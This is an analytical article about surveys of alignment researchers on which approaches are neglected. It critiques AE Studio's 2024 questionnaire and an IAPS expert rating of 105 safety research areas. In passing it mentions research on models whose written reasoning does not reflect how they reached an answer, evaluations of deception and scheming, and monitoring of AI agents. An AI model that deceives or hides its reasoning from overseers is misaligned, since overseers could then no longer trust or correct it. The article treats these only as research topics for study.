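# Surveys of alignment researchers on which research approaches are neglected

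## What it means to call a research approach neglected

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits all do it, but until recently very few people worked on it. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated that in 2022 about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. People in the field disagree, often sharply, about which approaches have any chance of working. Since 2023 several groups have asked alignment researchers which lines of work are promising, well covered or short of people, and others have published yearly reviews of who is working on what.

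These surveys are of interest partly because they might show whether the field neglects some approaches, particularly theory. An approach is neglected if it receives less effort than it should, so that one more researcher would add more there than elsewhere. Calling an approach neglected therefore involves both a fact about where people work and a judgment about where they should work, and a survey can easily cover only one of these.

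### Experiment and theory

Empirical researchers learn from experiments on existing models. Betley and colleagues (2025), for instance, fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Lindsay and colleagues (2025) traced the internal circuits behind particular model behaviours, then intervened on those circuits to check their causal explanations. In one case they traced, the model's written reasoning did not reflect how it had reached its answer.

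Conceptual and theoretical research uses definitions, arguments or proofs. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued that training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) tried to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Their paper belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

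In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses all four papers as examples and defines conceptual research by how other people can check the work. Experiments can support or undermine an empirical claim, but people can only evaluate conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it. By this test, Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual breakthrough but not conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and the predictions. Carlsmith therefore classes mathematics as "normal science", whereas 80,000 Hours puts conceptual and mathematical work together at the theoretical end of a spectrum. The wider grouping is more useful for reading surveys. The narrower one is awkward to apply even to Carlsmith's own list, where Garrabrant's paper counts as conceptual although it is full of theorems, presumably because the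 hard part is judging whether the formalism captures the right thing.

Some ideas call for both conceptual and empirical research. Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a human judge who could not have settled the question alone. Carlsmith lists the proposal as conceptual, since researchers had to assess it before they could test it. He also describes a test that would be ordinary empirical research, in which researchers assign one AI the true answer and another the false one, then see whether an initially ignorant judge reaches the true answer.

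Borderline cases like this affect the headcounts. adamShimi (2021) proposed much the same split in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most associated with agent foundations, asked where software experiments on foundations outside mainstream machine learning would fit. adamShimi answered that the experiments were applied and the rest conceptual, and that the division classifies research, not researchers. Anyone counting researchers must still assign someone who does both kinds of work to one category, or else count in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work and a researcher can count as half in each category.

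The same post contains an early version of the complaint about theory. adamShimi wrote that MIRI was "pretty much the whole field" around 2014, and that by 2021 applied work had "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in researchers, publications and prestige. His explanation was that applied work fits inside machine learning, gets into its conferences and uses skills that universities teach. This history may well be right, but it is about the relative size of the two kinds of work, and it would take a further argument to show that conceptual work is neglected.

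### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual form of that argument comes from philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that donors ask the fewest critical questions about which cause to support, though that choice probably matters most. Two years later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, he gave three criteria for making it. Importance is how much good a victory would do, and tractability is how likely a victory is. Crowdedness is how much of the existing effort already pushes towards similar goals, and what gaps it leaves. Later writers used the opposite of crowdedness and called it neglectedness. Karnofsky's team at GiveWell Labs became the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours adopted the criteria for choosing careers and also recommends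 them for comparing projects inside one area, such as research into malaria or HIV, which is also how they are used to compare alignment approaches.

In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, turned the criteria into ratios. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the units cancel when one multiplies the three, which leaves good done per extra person or dollar:

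$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The factors on the left are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Adding one researcher to an area that has 10 is a 10 per cent increase, compared with 1 per cent in an area that has 100. Neglectedness in this technical sense therefore measures only how few people work in an area, and a very neglected area can still be a bad one to work in. In the everyday sense, a neglected area gets less effort than it should, which corresponds to the product of all three factors being higher there than in other areas. People often switch between the two senses.

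A field that nobody works in may still not be worth entering. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which would be hugely important but is worthless to pursue because it cannot succeed. In another of the article's examples, one worker is enough, so pushing a paramedic aside to perform CPR yourself achieves nothing. Most real cases are less extreme, and additional work gradually does less good. Bed nets, for example, go first to the places with the most malaria, then to people at lower risk, until almost everyone has one.

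Whether a research area is neglected depends on how much effort it gets relative to how much it merits. Open Philanthropy looks for parts of a cause that receive little support "relative to their importance". By Coefficient Giving's figures, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times the research funding, or about twelve times as much per death. This is decent first evidence that tuberculosis research is neglected, though it leaves out how much good the next dollar would do in either field. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, treats the three criteria as stand-ins for the good done by the next dollar, for use when cost-effectiveness is too hard to estimate directly. Her ideal is to move money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. In her hypothetical example, a donor fully following this rule would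 fund both malaria treatment in Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. The malaria programme would be much larger, but the small cancer programme would not be neglected.

An early attempt to rate AI safety topics mixed up the two senses of "neglected". Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote a post for the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series that covered only problems open to experiment and rated them with dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Building AI systems that do moral philosophy got three dots for neglectedness, because no one was working on it, and one for tractability. Power-averseness, which means training models not to acquire more power than they need, also got three for neglectedness, with "a handful of people" working on it, but two for tractability. The neglectedness ratings reflect how many people work on a topic, and the case for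 assigning someone to either topic depends on the ratings for importance and tractability.

Some people also think neglectedness is a poor guide altogether. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay by the forum user Arepo, argues that it ignores how steeply returns diminish, and that it fails where work does little good until someone ties all of it together at the end. On the first objection, two areas might have ten people each, but an eleventh could find plenty to do in one and nothing in the other. The second objection applies directly to theory. In the exchange under adamShimi's post, Bensinger said that MIRI had diversified away from agent foundations mainly because it had come to expect advanced AI sooner, and so gave more weight to the possibility that there was not enough time to finish the core of the programme. He added that MIRI still thought marginal progress there was useful. Someone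 who shares the worry about time but doubts that partial progress is useful can agree that agent foundations is tiny and important and still not want another person to work on it.

### Four questions that sound alike

Survey designers can get at all this through several different questions, and respondents can quite consistently give a different verdict on each.

Surveys can ask how promising an approach is. The resulting promise rating is a judgment of how worthwhile the approach is, regardless of how much effort it already receives, so a high rating for a crowded approach is no reason to send more people there. The word "promising" is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* observed that people may be readier to call a less developed cause "promising" than one already at full size, even when they think the less developed cause deserves lower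 priority.

Surveys can ask whether an approach is short of people, which sounds closer to neglect but is also ambiguous. 80,000 Hours reports that theoretical AI safety has fewer roles than empirical work, especially for people who carry out research without leading it. Such a field may have few researchers and still turn applicants away, in which case it lacks money or managers. Karnofsky made a similar point about policy causes, which may have plenty of academic research but hardly any think-tank work.

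A question about coverage is about how much of the range of plausible approaches the field as a whole currently explores. Someone who answers "too little" has said that approaches are missing, but not which ones. They could be theoretical approaches or experiments nobody has thought to run.

Only the marginal question, about where the next researcher or dollar should go given the present allocation, is directly about neglect. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* bases its whole comparison on what "an additional person" could achieve. The marginal question still needs careful wording, because the best use of the next dollar can differ from the best use of the next person. The best use of a person also depends on their skills, and a strong mathematician and a strong software engineer should probably get different advice. Respondents who picture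 a typical newcomer are therefore answering a different question from those who picture a gifted theorist.

### The neglect gap

Where respondents say how they would divide the field's effort, a simple subtraction gives a usable measure:

$$\text{neglect gap} = \text{mean share of effort respondents want for an area} - \text{its actual share}$$

A positive gap means that respondents, on average, want more effort on an approach than it currently receives. The following example uses an invented field of 100 researchers. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and tend to do, interpretability is the study of their internal workings, and oversight is the set of methods for supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check.

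| Area (all figures invented) | Researchers now | Mean share wanted | Neglect gap, in points | Mean promise rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 35 | 30% | −5 | 5.6 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 28% | −2 | 5.1 |
| Oversight | 25 | 27% | +2 | 5.8 |
| Theory | 10 | 15% | +5 | 3.9 |

Theory has the lowest promise rating by a wide margin, and respondents want fewer researchers on it than on any other area. It is also the most neglected area in the table, because they want 15 researchers on it and there are 10. From the ratings alone, a reader would correctly conclude that the field thinks little of theory, but might also conclude that it has enough researchers, which these respondents don't believe. Evaluations are the reverse case, because respondents rate them well but want fewer researchers on them than there are now.

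The gap should track the value of one more researcher if the good an area does grows with the logarithm of its staff. This is a standard assumption for diminishing returns, and the EA Forum entry says the framework suits such cases best. An area with weight *v* and *N* researchers then has value *v* ln *N*, and one more person adds about *v*/*N*. The total across areas is highest when *v*/*N* is the same everywhere, which happens when each area's share of the staff equals its share of the weights. If the weights are the shares respondents want, one more theorist adds 1.5 units (15/10), while one more person adds 1.08 (27/25) in oversight and 0.86 (30/35) in evaluations. The figures change with other kinds of returns, and they could mislead badly for a research programme that produces value only when complete.

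The mean can hide disagreement among respondents. If three respondents in four want 5 per cent for theory and the fourth wants 45, the mean is still 15 and the gap still +5, although most respondents think theory has too many people. Such a split is plausible. Carlsmith says he has met people who think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters and others who think it is basically irrelevant. A median or the full spread of answers would show this.

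The gaps in any such table also add up to zero, so they can't show whether alignment research as a whole is too small. The actual share depends on who is counted. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours includes only resources meant to solve the problem when it scores neglectedness, because counting accidental contributions proved impractical. But its careers guide says that a lot of relevant academic work, including work on interpretability and adversarial examples, isn't labelled as related to existential risk. Leaving that work out makes empirical research look smaller than it is and so inflates theory's share.

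*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a questionnaire that about 125 alignment researchers answered. Other studies gathered expert ratings of 105 research areas, or interviewed and polled senior figures in AI safety. Yearly reviews list the active research agendas and estimate their staffing. An agenda is a named line of work with its own problem, method and account of how success would help. The entry for Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, for example, gives 15 full-time equivalents. There are also data on what researchers actually work on. Most of these studies did not ask about neglect directly, so any neglect gap has to be estimated by comparing one group's answers with another group's counts of who works on what.

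## The 2024 questionnaire of about 125 alignment researchers

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment research team, surveyed alignment researchers about themselves and their field. About 125 people answered, and Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and Florin Pop published the results in May. Much of the questionnaire was about personality, moral values and politics. The parts relevant to neglect are ratings of how promising research approaches are, two statements about the state of the field, and an optional written question. Only the written question was directly about neglect.

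AE Studio had a stake in the answers. According to the copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *AE Studio* (2026), it funds its alignment research with profits from its consulting business and focuses on "neglected approaches", which few others are pursuing. The programme's entry in Shallow Review describes a team that looks for overlooked ideas, works with theorists who could use engineering help, and builds prototypes. The team prefers ideas with a "negative alignment tax", meaning that they would make an AI system more capable as well as more aligned. One of its ideas is self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope of making it more honest. Berg and colleagues were open about AE Studio's stake in the answers and said they had tried to balance plain reporting of the results with their own views on what they implied.

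### Recruitment and questions

AE Studio found almost all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where a lot of alignment research first appears, and on the EA Forum, where it was also surveying about 250 effective altruists. The recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, linked to a Google Form and promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for every alignment researcher who completed it. A commenter asked whether taking an introductory course or joining a training programme was enough to count as an alignment researcher. AE Studio answered that the form would ask about this, and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond.

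The rule for donations was stricter, and only researchers who currently had grant funding qualified. There were 93 donations, totaling $3,720, and none for responses that arrived after 9 March. Of the other 30 or so respondents, some were presumably ineligible and others late.

Respondents rated most statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They first gave their own view of each statement, such as that alignment research is on track to solve alignment, and later predicted what the alignment community as a whole believed. AE Studio wanted to know whether the community misjudges its own views, and on several questions it did. For example, most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most intellectual work, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did.

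### Who answered

Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been involved in alignment for two years or more, but 18 per cent, or about 22 people, said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Those who named an employer came from two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, training programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp, and some very small groups. No one named MIRI or Google DeepMind, although respondents from either could have kept their employer private. If no one from MIRI took part, that would affect the ratings of theory most.

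One commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the forum version of the write-up, had started the questionnaire and given up. It was long, with compulsory questions that the commenter found badly phrased and had no interest in answering. The commenter suspected that busy researchers would not bother with it, especially when it came from a new for-profit organization that few of them had heard of. The commenter guessed that the people who finished were mostly junior and less involved, often without a full job in alignment, and that the "org leaders" among them ran small or informal organizations. The commenter labelled these claims as speculation, written in haste after a skim.

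The survey team replied with the list of employers and said that about 80 per cent of respondents were receiving some form of funding for alignment work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. They also disputed that taking part was a poor use of time. A $40 donation for 15 minutes comes to $160 an hour, roughly the hourly pay on a $330,000 salary, and they assumed that people in this field would give some of their income to charity anyway.

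The reply makes a good case that most respondents were working on alignment, but a much weaker case against the charge that they were junior. An organisation is listed if even one person there answered, and funding "of some form" could include a stipend on a training programme. AI Safety Camp, which takes on many people new to the field, received 37 of the 93 donations, and MATS received 26. That may reflect who answered, or only which organisations respondents thought could best use the money.

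A junior sample would bias the results little if junior and senior researchers hold similar views. The authors report that stricter rules about whom to include made no statistical difference to their key results, which is somewhat reassuring. But with 22 leaders and about 100 others, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it were at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a moderate one. Stricter inclusion rules also can't recover the views of people who quit the questionnaire halfway through.

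It is also unclear what fraction of the field the survey reached. The 80,000 Hours estimate of about 300 people in 2022 would make 125 a large fraction, but that estimate did not cover everyone "associated with alignment", and the field had grown since. The respondents are best treated as a convenience sample: people who were easy to reach or volunteered, and who read LessWrong or knew someone who did.

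### Ratings of four kinds of work

For the promise ratings, Berg and colleagues took four broad groups from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), an inventory of research programmes. Corrigibility, in the last group, means accepting correction from people.

| Group | Examples | Place in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding existing models | Evaluations, interpretability | 1 |
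| Controlling the AI | Eliminating deception, fine-tuning and model edits, goal robustness | 2 |
| Making the AI solve it | OpenAI's "superalignment" programme, which aimed to use AI systems to help align more capable ones | 3 |
| Theory | Provably safe architectures, corrigibility | 4 |

To get this order, the authors scored each answer from −2 ("very unpromising") to +2 ("very promising") and added up the points. The totals are in a chart, and the text gives only the order. For the full distributions, the anonymised answers and analysis code are in AE Studio's public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*. MATS commented that its own applicants and mentors had similar priorities.

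Respondents rated only how promising each group was, so the ratings don't show where they wanted more people. They could rate all four groups very promising, so they may have thought theory promising even though they rated it below the other three.

The theory group also combines approaches that people rate quite differently. In the September 2024 post *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio's own team was more excited about agent foundations and "safeguarded AI" than about corrigibility-style approaches, which it thought put too much weight on oversight and control. All of these would naturally go under theory, so a respondent who shared the team's opinions would have had to average them into a single rating. A low total could also come from widespread doubts about one part of the group.

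Respondents predicted the order correctly, and the authors call the community "impressively accurate" on this point. If so, theory's low standing is widely known, and a young researcher who avoids theory for that reason is right about what colleagues think. But the matching totals are weaker evidence than they look, because predicted and actual totals would also match exactly if every respondent simply assumed that everyone else agreed with them. A better test would be whether respondents who rate theory highly still predict that the community doesn't. The survey collected both answers from each person, so the public data should allow this.

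### Impatience and support for theory

The appendix to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* contains one finding about who favours theory. The questionnaire included part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a psychological test that asks people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. From their choices one can estimate *k*, a measure of how steeply they discount the future. In the usual model, an amount *A* that arrives after *D* days has a present value of

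$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

so someone who is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in 100 days has a *k* of 0.01. Alignment researchers had very low discount rates overall. Those with higher values of *k* tended to see more promise in theory (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). The authors call the correlation moderate, and suggest that people who discount the future more steeply may feel less urgency about alignment, and so be readier to support work with no immediate use.

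Most researchers would call a correlation of 0.19 small. Squaring it gives 0.036, so differences in discounting account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of theory. With about 125 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.35.

It was also one of many relationships that could have turned up. The authors measured five personality traits, three moral foundations, risk-taking, self-control and communal orientation as well as discounting. That makes at least 12 scores, which they could compare with four promise ratings. If all 48 pairs were in truth unrelated, and the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would be

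$$1 - 0.97^{48} \approx 0.77$$

Even for the 12 pairs that involve theory, the chance would be 31 per cent. These figures are rough because tests on the same people are not really independent. The authors don't say how many relationships they examined, but it was probably more than 48. They also trained a classifier to predict researchers' answers to the alignment questions from their trait scores, and they compared men with women and leaders with everyone else. In a comment, Berg mentioned another significant difference, from questions about geography, that is not in the write-up. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so with only 12 tests a p-value would have to be below about 0.004.

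The proposed explanation doesn't help, because the opposite finding would have been just as easy to explain. Theory takes a long time to produce results, if it produces any, so one might expect patient people to favour it. The authors presented the result as miscellaneous and described the whole project as exploratory. The result is too weak to show why some researchers support theory.

### Whether the field is on track

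Respondents generally disagreed with the two agree-or-disagree items about the field as a whole: that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and that it covers the range of plausible approaches well. The write-up again shows the distributions only in charts, but AE Studio has since given a figure for the first item. According to its website copy in Longterm Wiki, fewer than one in ten respondents believed that today's methods would solve the core problem in time. The scale had a midpoint, so some of the rest may have been undecided rather than in disagreement.

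Another item was about whether the field will have made significant progress on alignment before AGI. Respondents were more hopeful about this than they had expected each other to be. The authors add, more cautiously, that respondents were at least "explicitly not pessimistic". A field can make significant progress on a problem and still fail to solve it, so this result doesn't contradict the one-in-ten figure. But a reader who knows only that figure will probably think the respondents were more despairing than they were.

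### What respondents called neglected

The direct question, one of three optional written questions, was "What, if anything, do you think is neglected in the current alignment research landscape?", with a follow-up asking why. The other two were about what typical alignment researchers are like and whether respondents had any other insights about the field.

The authors had a lot of text to deal with and admitted to having strong opinions on the subject, so they had a language model write an overview of the answers. They released it together with the anonymised answers. The overview is about 60 per cent as long as the already long write-up. The authors drew their own four main takeaways from it, which they described as "opinionated". The takeaways cover all three questions together, so it isn't always clear which remarks were about neglect.

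Respondents wanted alignment researchers to work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. In the comments, the authors added neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy, and several respondents specifically named epistemology. One complained that the field is "dominated by computer scientists who don't know much about human nature". Brain-like AGI, the study of how to make AI safe if it works on similar principles to the human brain, also came up as neglected and as a good area for newcomers. Respondents also complained that the community is small and insular, follows a few thought leaders, coordinates poorly and has no objective way to measure whether its research is having an impact.

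In one rating item, which supports the point about disciplines, more than 55 per cent of respondents agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. This item is closer to a marginal question than the promise ratings are, because "more" refers to a change from the present situation. But respondents could agree without saying what the field should do less of.

The write-up gives no counts for the written answers, so it does not show how many respondents, if any, named theory. Some of the suggestions could be classed as either theoretical or empirical. Game theory and epistemology overlap with agent foundations, whereas most behavioural science is experimental. Summarising the answers with a language model makes frequencies even harder to recover, because one person's unusual idea can get as much space as a complaint shared by twenty.

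Using the model somewhat limited how much the authors' opinions could affect the reading of the answers, but the authors then chose which points to highlight. Brain-like AGI and cognitive science are both close to AE Studio's interests, since the research that most excites its team draws on theories of attention, empathy and how people understand other minds. This doesn't mean the authors misreported anything. It would be more convincing to have two people with no stake in the result independently sort the answers into categories, then publish the counts. That still wouldn't correct for the question being optional, which probably made people with a favourite neglected idea more likely to answer it.

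### From "not on track" to "fund neglected approaches"

Berg and colleagues think that researchers should pursue additional approaches if the field is not on track and its coverage is poor, and that the survey "lends additional credence" to pursuing neglected ones. This claim is modest, but it still goes beyond what respondents said.

A researcher who thinks the field is not on track may have no particular reason to want more unusual approaches. They may think that too few people are working on the right approaches, or that the approaches are fine but there is too little time. More than 60 per cent of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which would give existing research longer to succeed and allow time for new ideas.

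The answers on coverage are better evidence, because they imply that the field is leaving plausible approaches unexplored. But medical researchers might agree that most candidate drugs for a disease are untested and still want the next grant to go to the one already in late-stage trials. The better choice depends on how good the untested candidates are likely to be, and the survey had no question about how good the unexplored approaches to alignment are likely to be.

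AE Studio does have an argument for this missing step. According to the AE Studio website, any one neglected idea may be a long shot, but a team that tries many of them is much more likely to find one that works. If *n* approaches each have an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Fifty approaches with a 1 per cent chance each would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success, and that would be an excellent use of a few hundred researchers. If the chance is 0.1 per cent each, the total falls to 5 per cent, and the same people might do more good in interpretability. Approaches that share an assumption will also tend to fail together, which lowers the total further. So the argument depends heavily on *p*. The promise ratings are the closest thing in the survey to an estimate of *p*, and the authors say the approaches they favour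 would probably all fall into the group that came last.

The authors discount those ratings because they suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability for offering tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. They also suspect that the field has settled into a "local optimum", better than anything close by but not the best available. This could well be true of some people, but the authors offer no evidence about respondents' motives, and they rely on the same people's judgment about coverage. Treating the two differently is defensible, since a researcher might drift towards prestigious work and still notice that the field has become narrow, but it would take separate evidence to show that this happened. The authors' warning against concluding from the ratings that all theorists should switch to interpretability is better supported.

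It is also somewhat unclear whether "neglected" work is theory at all. Berg and colleagues say their approaches would go in the theory group, but Shallow Review classes the general approach of AE Studio's programme as engineering and describes the ideas it looks for as empirical. Self-other overlap is a training method that researchers can test by training a model. Berg and colleagues seem to use "theory" partly as a label for whatever lies outside the mainstream. Conceptual and theoretical research is only part of that, so a case for funding AE Studio's programme is not necessarily a case for funding agent foundations.

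### Later uses of the survey

AE Studio has continued to cite the survey in support of its research. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that, among "over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers", about 70 per cent disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance AI capabilities, and about 65 per cent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The post recommends neglected approaches that would improve both alignment and capabilities. But the answers show only that most respondents would tolerate such research, not that they expect anyone to find techniques that do both. Two respondents had also told AE Studio that the questions were unclear.

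The descriptions of the sample have also become more flattering. By March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki, AE Studio's website attributed the one-in-ten figure to "top alignment researchers". That description fits poorly, because the respondents answered an open invitation, most were under 30, and about 60 per cent had less than two years in the field.

In a newer version of its page, AE Studio drops the word "top", no longer mentions a survey, and presents the one-in-ten figure as what alignment researchers believe about today's methods. It then criticises three current safety methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its outputs), refusal training and output classifiers. Respondents had been judging alignment research as a whole, including interpretability and theory, so the figure does not measure their opinion of those three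 methods. AE Studio does not appear to have repeated the survey, so its claim about today's methods rests on answers from early 2024.

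## Expert ratings of 105 research areas

AE Studio's respondents had to give all of theory a single rating. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI safety into 105 research areas and asked specialists to rate the ones they knew. Decision theory, embedded agency, formal verification and several other kinds of theory are rated separately, so the results can show which kinds experts rate low and, to some extent, why. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the survey in May 2025 to help funders choose between areas. The paper calls its subject "reliability and security", but the version for the machine-learning conference ICML uses "safety" instead of "reliability".

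### Who rated the areas

The IAPS team based its list largely on a 2024 paper by Usman Anwar and colleagues about open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs), then revised it with help from about 15 specialists. The team grouped the 105 areas into 20 categories and left out governance. Respondents later suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list.

For each area, the team chose papers it considered good examples of the work and invited their first authors and some of their co-authors. It also invited other specialists found through literature searches and recommendations. It sent 470 invitations on 21 December 2024 and another 45 in February, aimed at categories with few responses. By 4 March 2025, 53 of the 515 people invited had rated at least one area. O'Brien and colleagues give the response rate as 10.6 per cent, but 53 out of 515 is 10.3 per cent.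 Their figure may come from an earlier count, since 50 replies to the first 470 invitations would give 10.6 per cent.

This is a better way to find experts than AE Studio's open invitation, although nine in ten of those invited did not take part. Of the 43 respondents who described their backgrounds, about half were academics and 84 per cent specialised in machine learning or computer science. The most common level of experience was five to ten years.

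Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the three to seven areas in each. They could skip an area or answer "don't know". Altogether they made 546 assessments, about ten per respondent and five per area. (The paper gives 5.2, the mean per area, as the mean per respondent.) Different people rated different fields, so someone who rated decision theory may not have rated evaluations.

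Between 10 and 12 people rated each area in the category for theoretical foundations and provable safety, more than in any other category except the science of evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues did not rank the 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on at least one of the two questions. This removed every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than LLMs. Ranks are therefore out of 76, although the paper describes the multi-agent areas as being in the top 30 "out of 105 total".

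### Importance, tractability and promise

Respondents answered two questions about each area on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For the importance question, they rated their agreement that solving an area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would greatly lower the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or an economic impact above $10 billion.

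For tractability, respondents said how far they agreed that spending roughly $10 million more on the area within two years would produce "significant, measurable advancements" on its main problems.

O'Brien and colleagues scored the answers from 1 to 5, averaged them for each area, and multiplied the two averages:

$$\text{promise} = \text{mean importance} \times \text{mean tractability}$$

The highest possible score is 25. They multiplied the two scores because they thought an area should do well on both questions before it gets priority. An area that scores 4 on both gets 16, while one that scores 5 and 3 gets 15.

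A weakness of this formula is that it treats strength of agreement as a measure of how much an area would reduce risk. A respondent who is certain that an area would reduce the risk by a modest but significant amount and one who expects it to remove most of the risk would both strongly agree, and both answers would count as 5. The threshold for severe harm makes this worse for research aimed at extreme outcomes, because a disaster that kills 101 people and human extinction both pass it. A theorist who thinks embedded agency matters mainly for AI systems far more capable than today's might reasonably doubt that solving it would greatly reduce the risk of harms that start at 100 deaths.

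### The highest-rated areas

The five areas with the highest promise scores are all about anticipating, testing for or monitoring dangerous behaviour.

| Rank | Area | What researchers do | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | Forecast which new abilities will appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
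| 2 | CBRN evaluations | Test what models know about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | Test how well models can deceive, plan and influence people | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | Build tools that track what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
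| 5 | Cyber evaluations | Test models' ability to attack or defend computer systems | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means very little. Three people rated the importance of the top area and all of them gave it 5. If one of them had chosen "neutral" instead, which scores 3, its promise would have been

$$\frac{5 + 5 + 3}{3} \times 4.25 \approx 18.4$$

and the area would have dropped from first place to sixth. Four of the top five have no more than four raters on either question, so one person's mood on the day could reorder most of the table.

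The general preference for evaluation and monitoring is better supported. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, and they largely agreed. Sixteen people rated the importance of detecting abilities that models have but do not show in tests, more than for any other area. That area ranked sixth, and its raters agreed more than those for any other area on the paper's list of strongest consensus. Evaluation methodology ranked 14th, with 14 people rating its importance and 15 rating its tractability.

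The paper's main list of 15 "most promising" areas contains a mistake that slightly affects theory. According to the text, every area on the list averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the 11th and 12th areas averaged 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. Exactly 15 areas in the full results meet the rule, so the authors seem to have accidentally printed the top 15 by promise. Applying the rule would add pluralistic value alignment, which is about serving people with different values, and an area on transparency and communication between AI agents. The second includes some fairly theoretical questions, such as how an agent's reasoning about others similar to itself affects whether it cooperates. The text places evaluation methodology 12th, where it would be on the corrected list.

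The paper also has less important inconsistencies. It gives the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.14 in the text and 4.00 in the table, and it ranks the research area on undisplayed abilities seventh in one place and sixth in another. O'Brien and colleagues posted the paper on 27 May 2025, and its preprint record lists no corrected version.

### Where theory came

O'Brien and colleagues report that theoretical approaches "clustered at the bottom". The table below lists the main theoretical areas, plus the area that came last. The ranks for importance alone are calculated from the paper's published averages, because the paper does not include them.

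| Area | What it is about | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank of 76 | Rank on importance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to reveal what it knows but doesn't report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 | 19 (tied) |
| Decision theory and rational agency | Formal rules for how an agent should choose | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 | 53 | 51 |
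| Formal verification | Mathematical proof that a system meets a safety specification | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 | 54 | 43 |
| Embedded agency | Agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 | 59 | 58 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | Why trained networks also work on new data | 2.67 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 8.89 | 68 | 71 (tied) |
| Causal incentives | Using cause and effect to work out what an objective encourages a system to do | 2.90 (10) | 2.90 (10) | 8.41 | 71 | 69 |
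| Optimisation and loss landscapes | How training algorithms find their way to a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | 76 | 75 (tied) |

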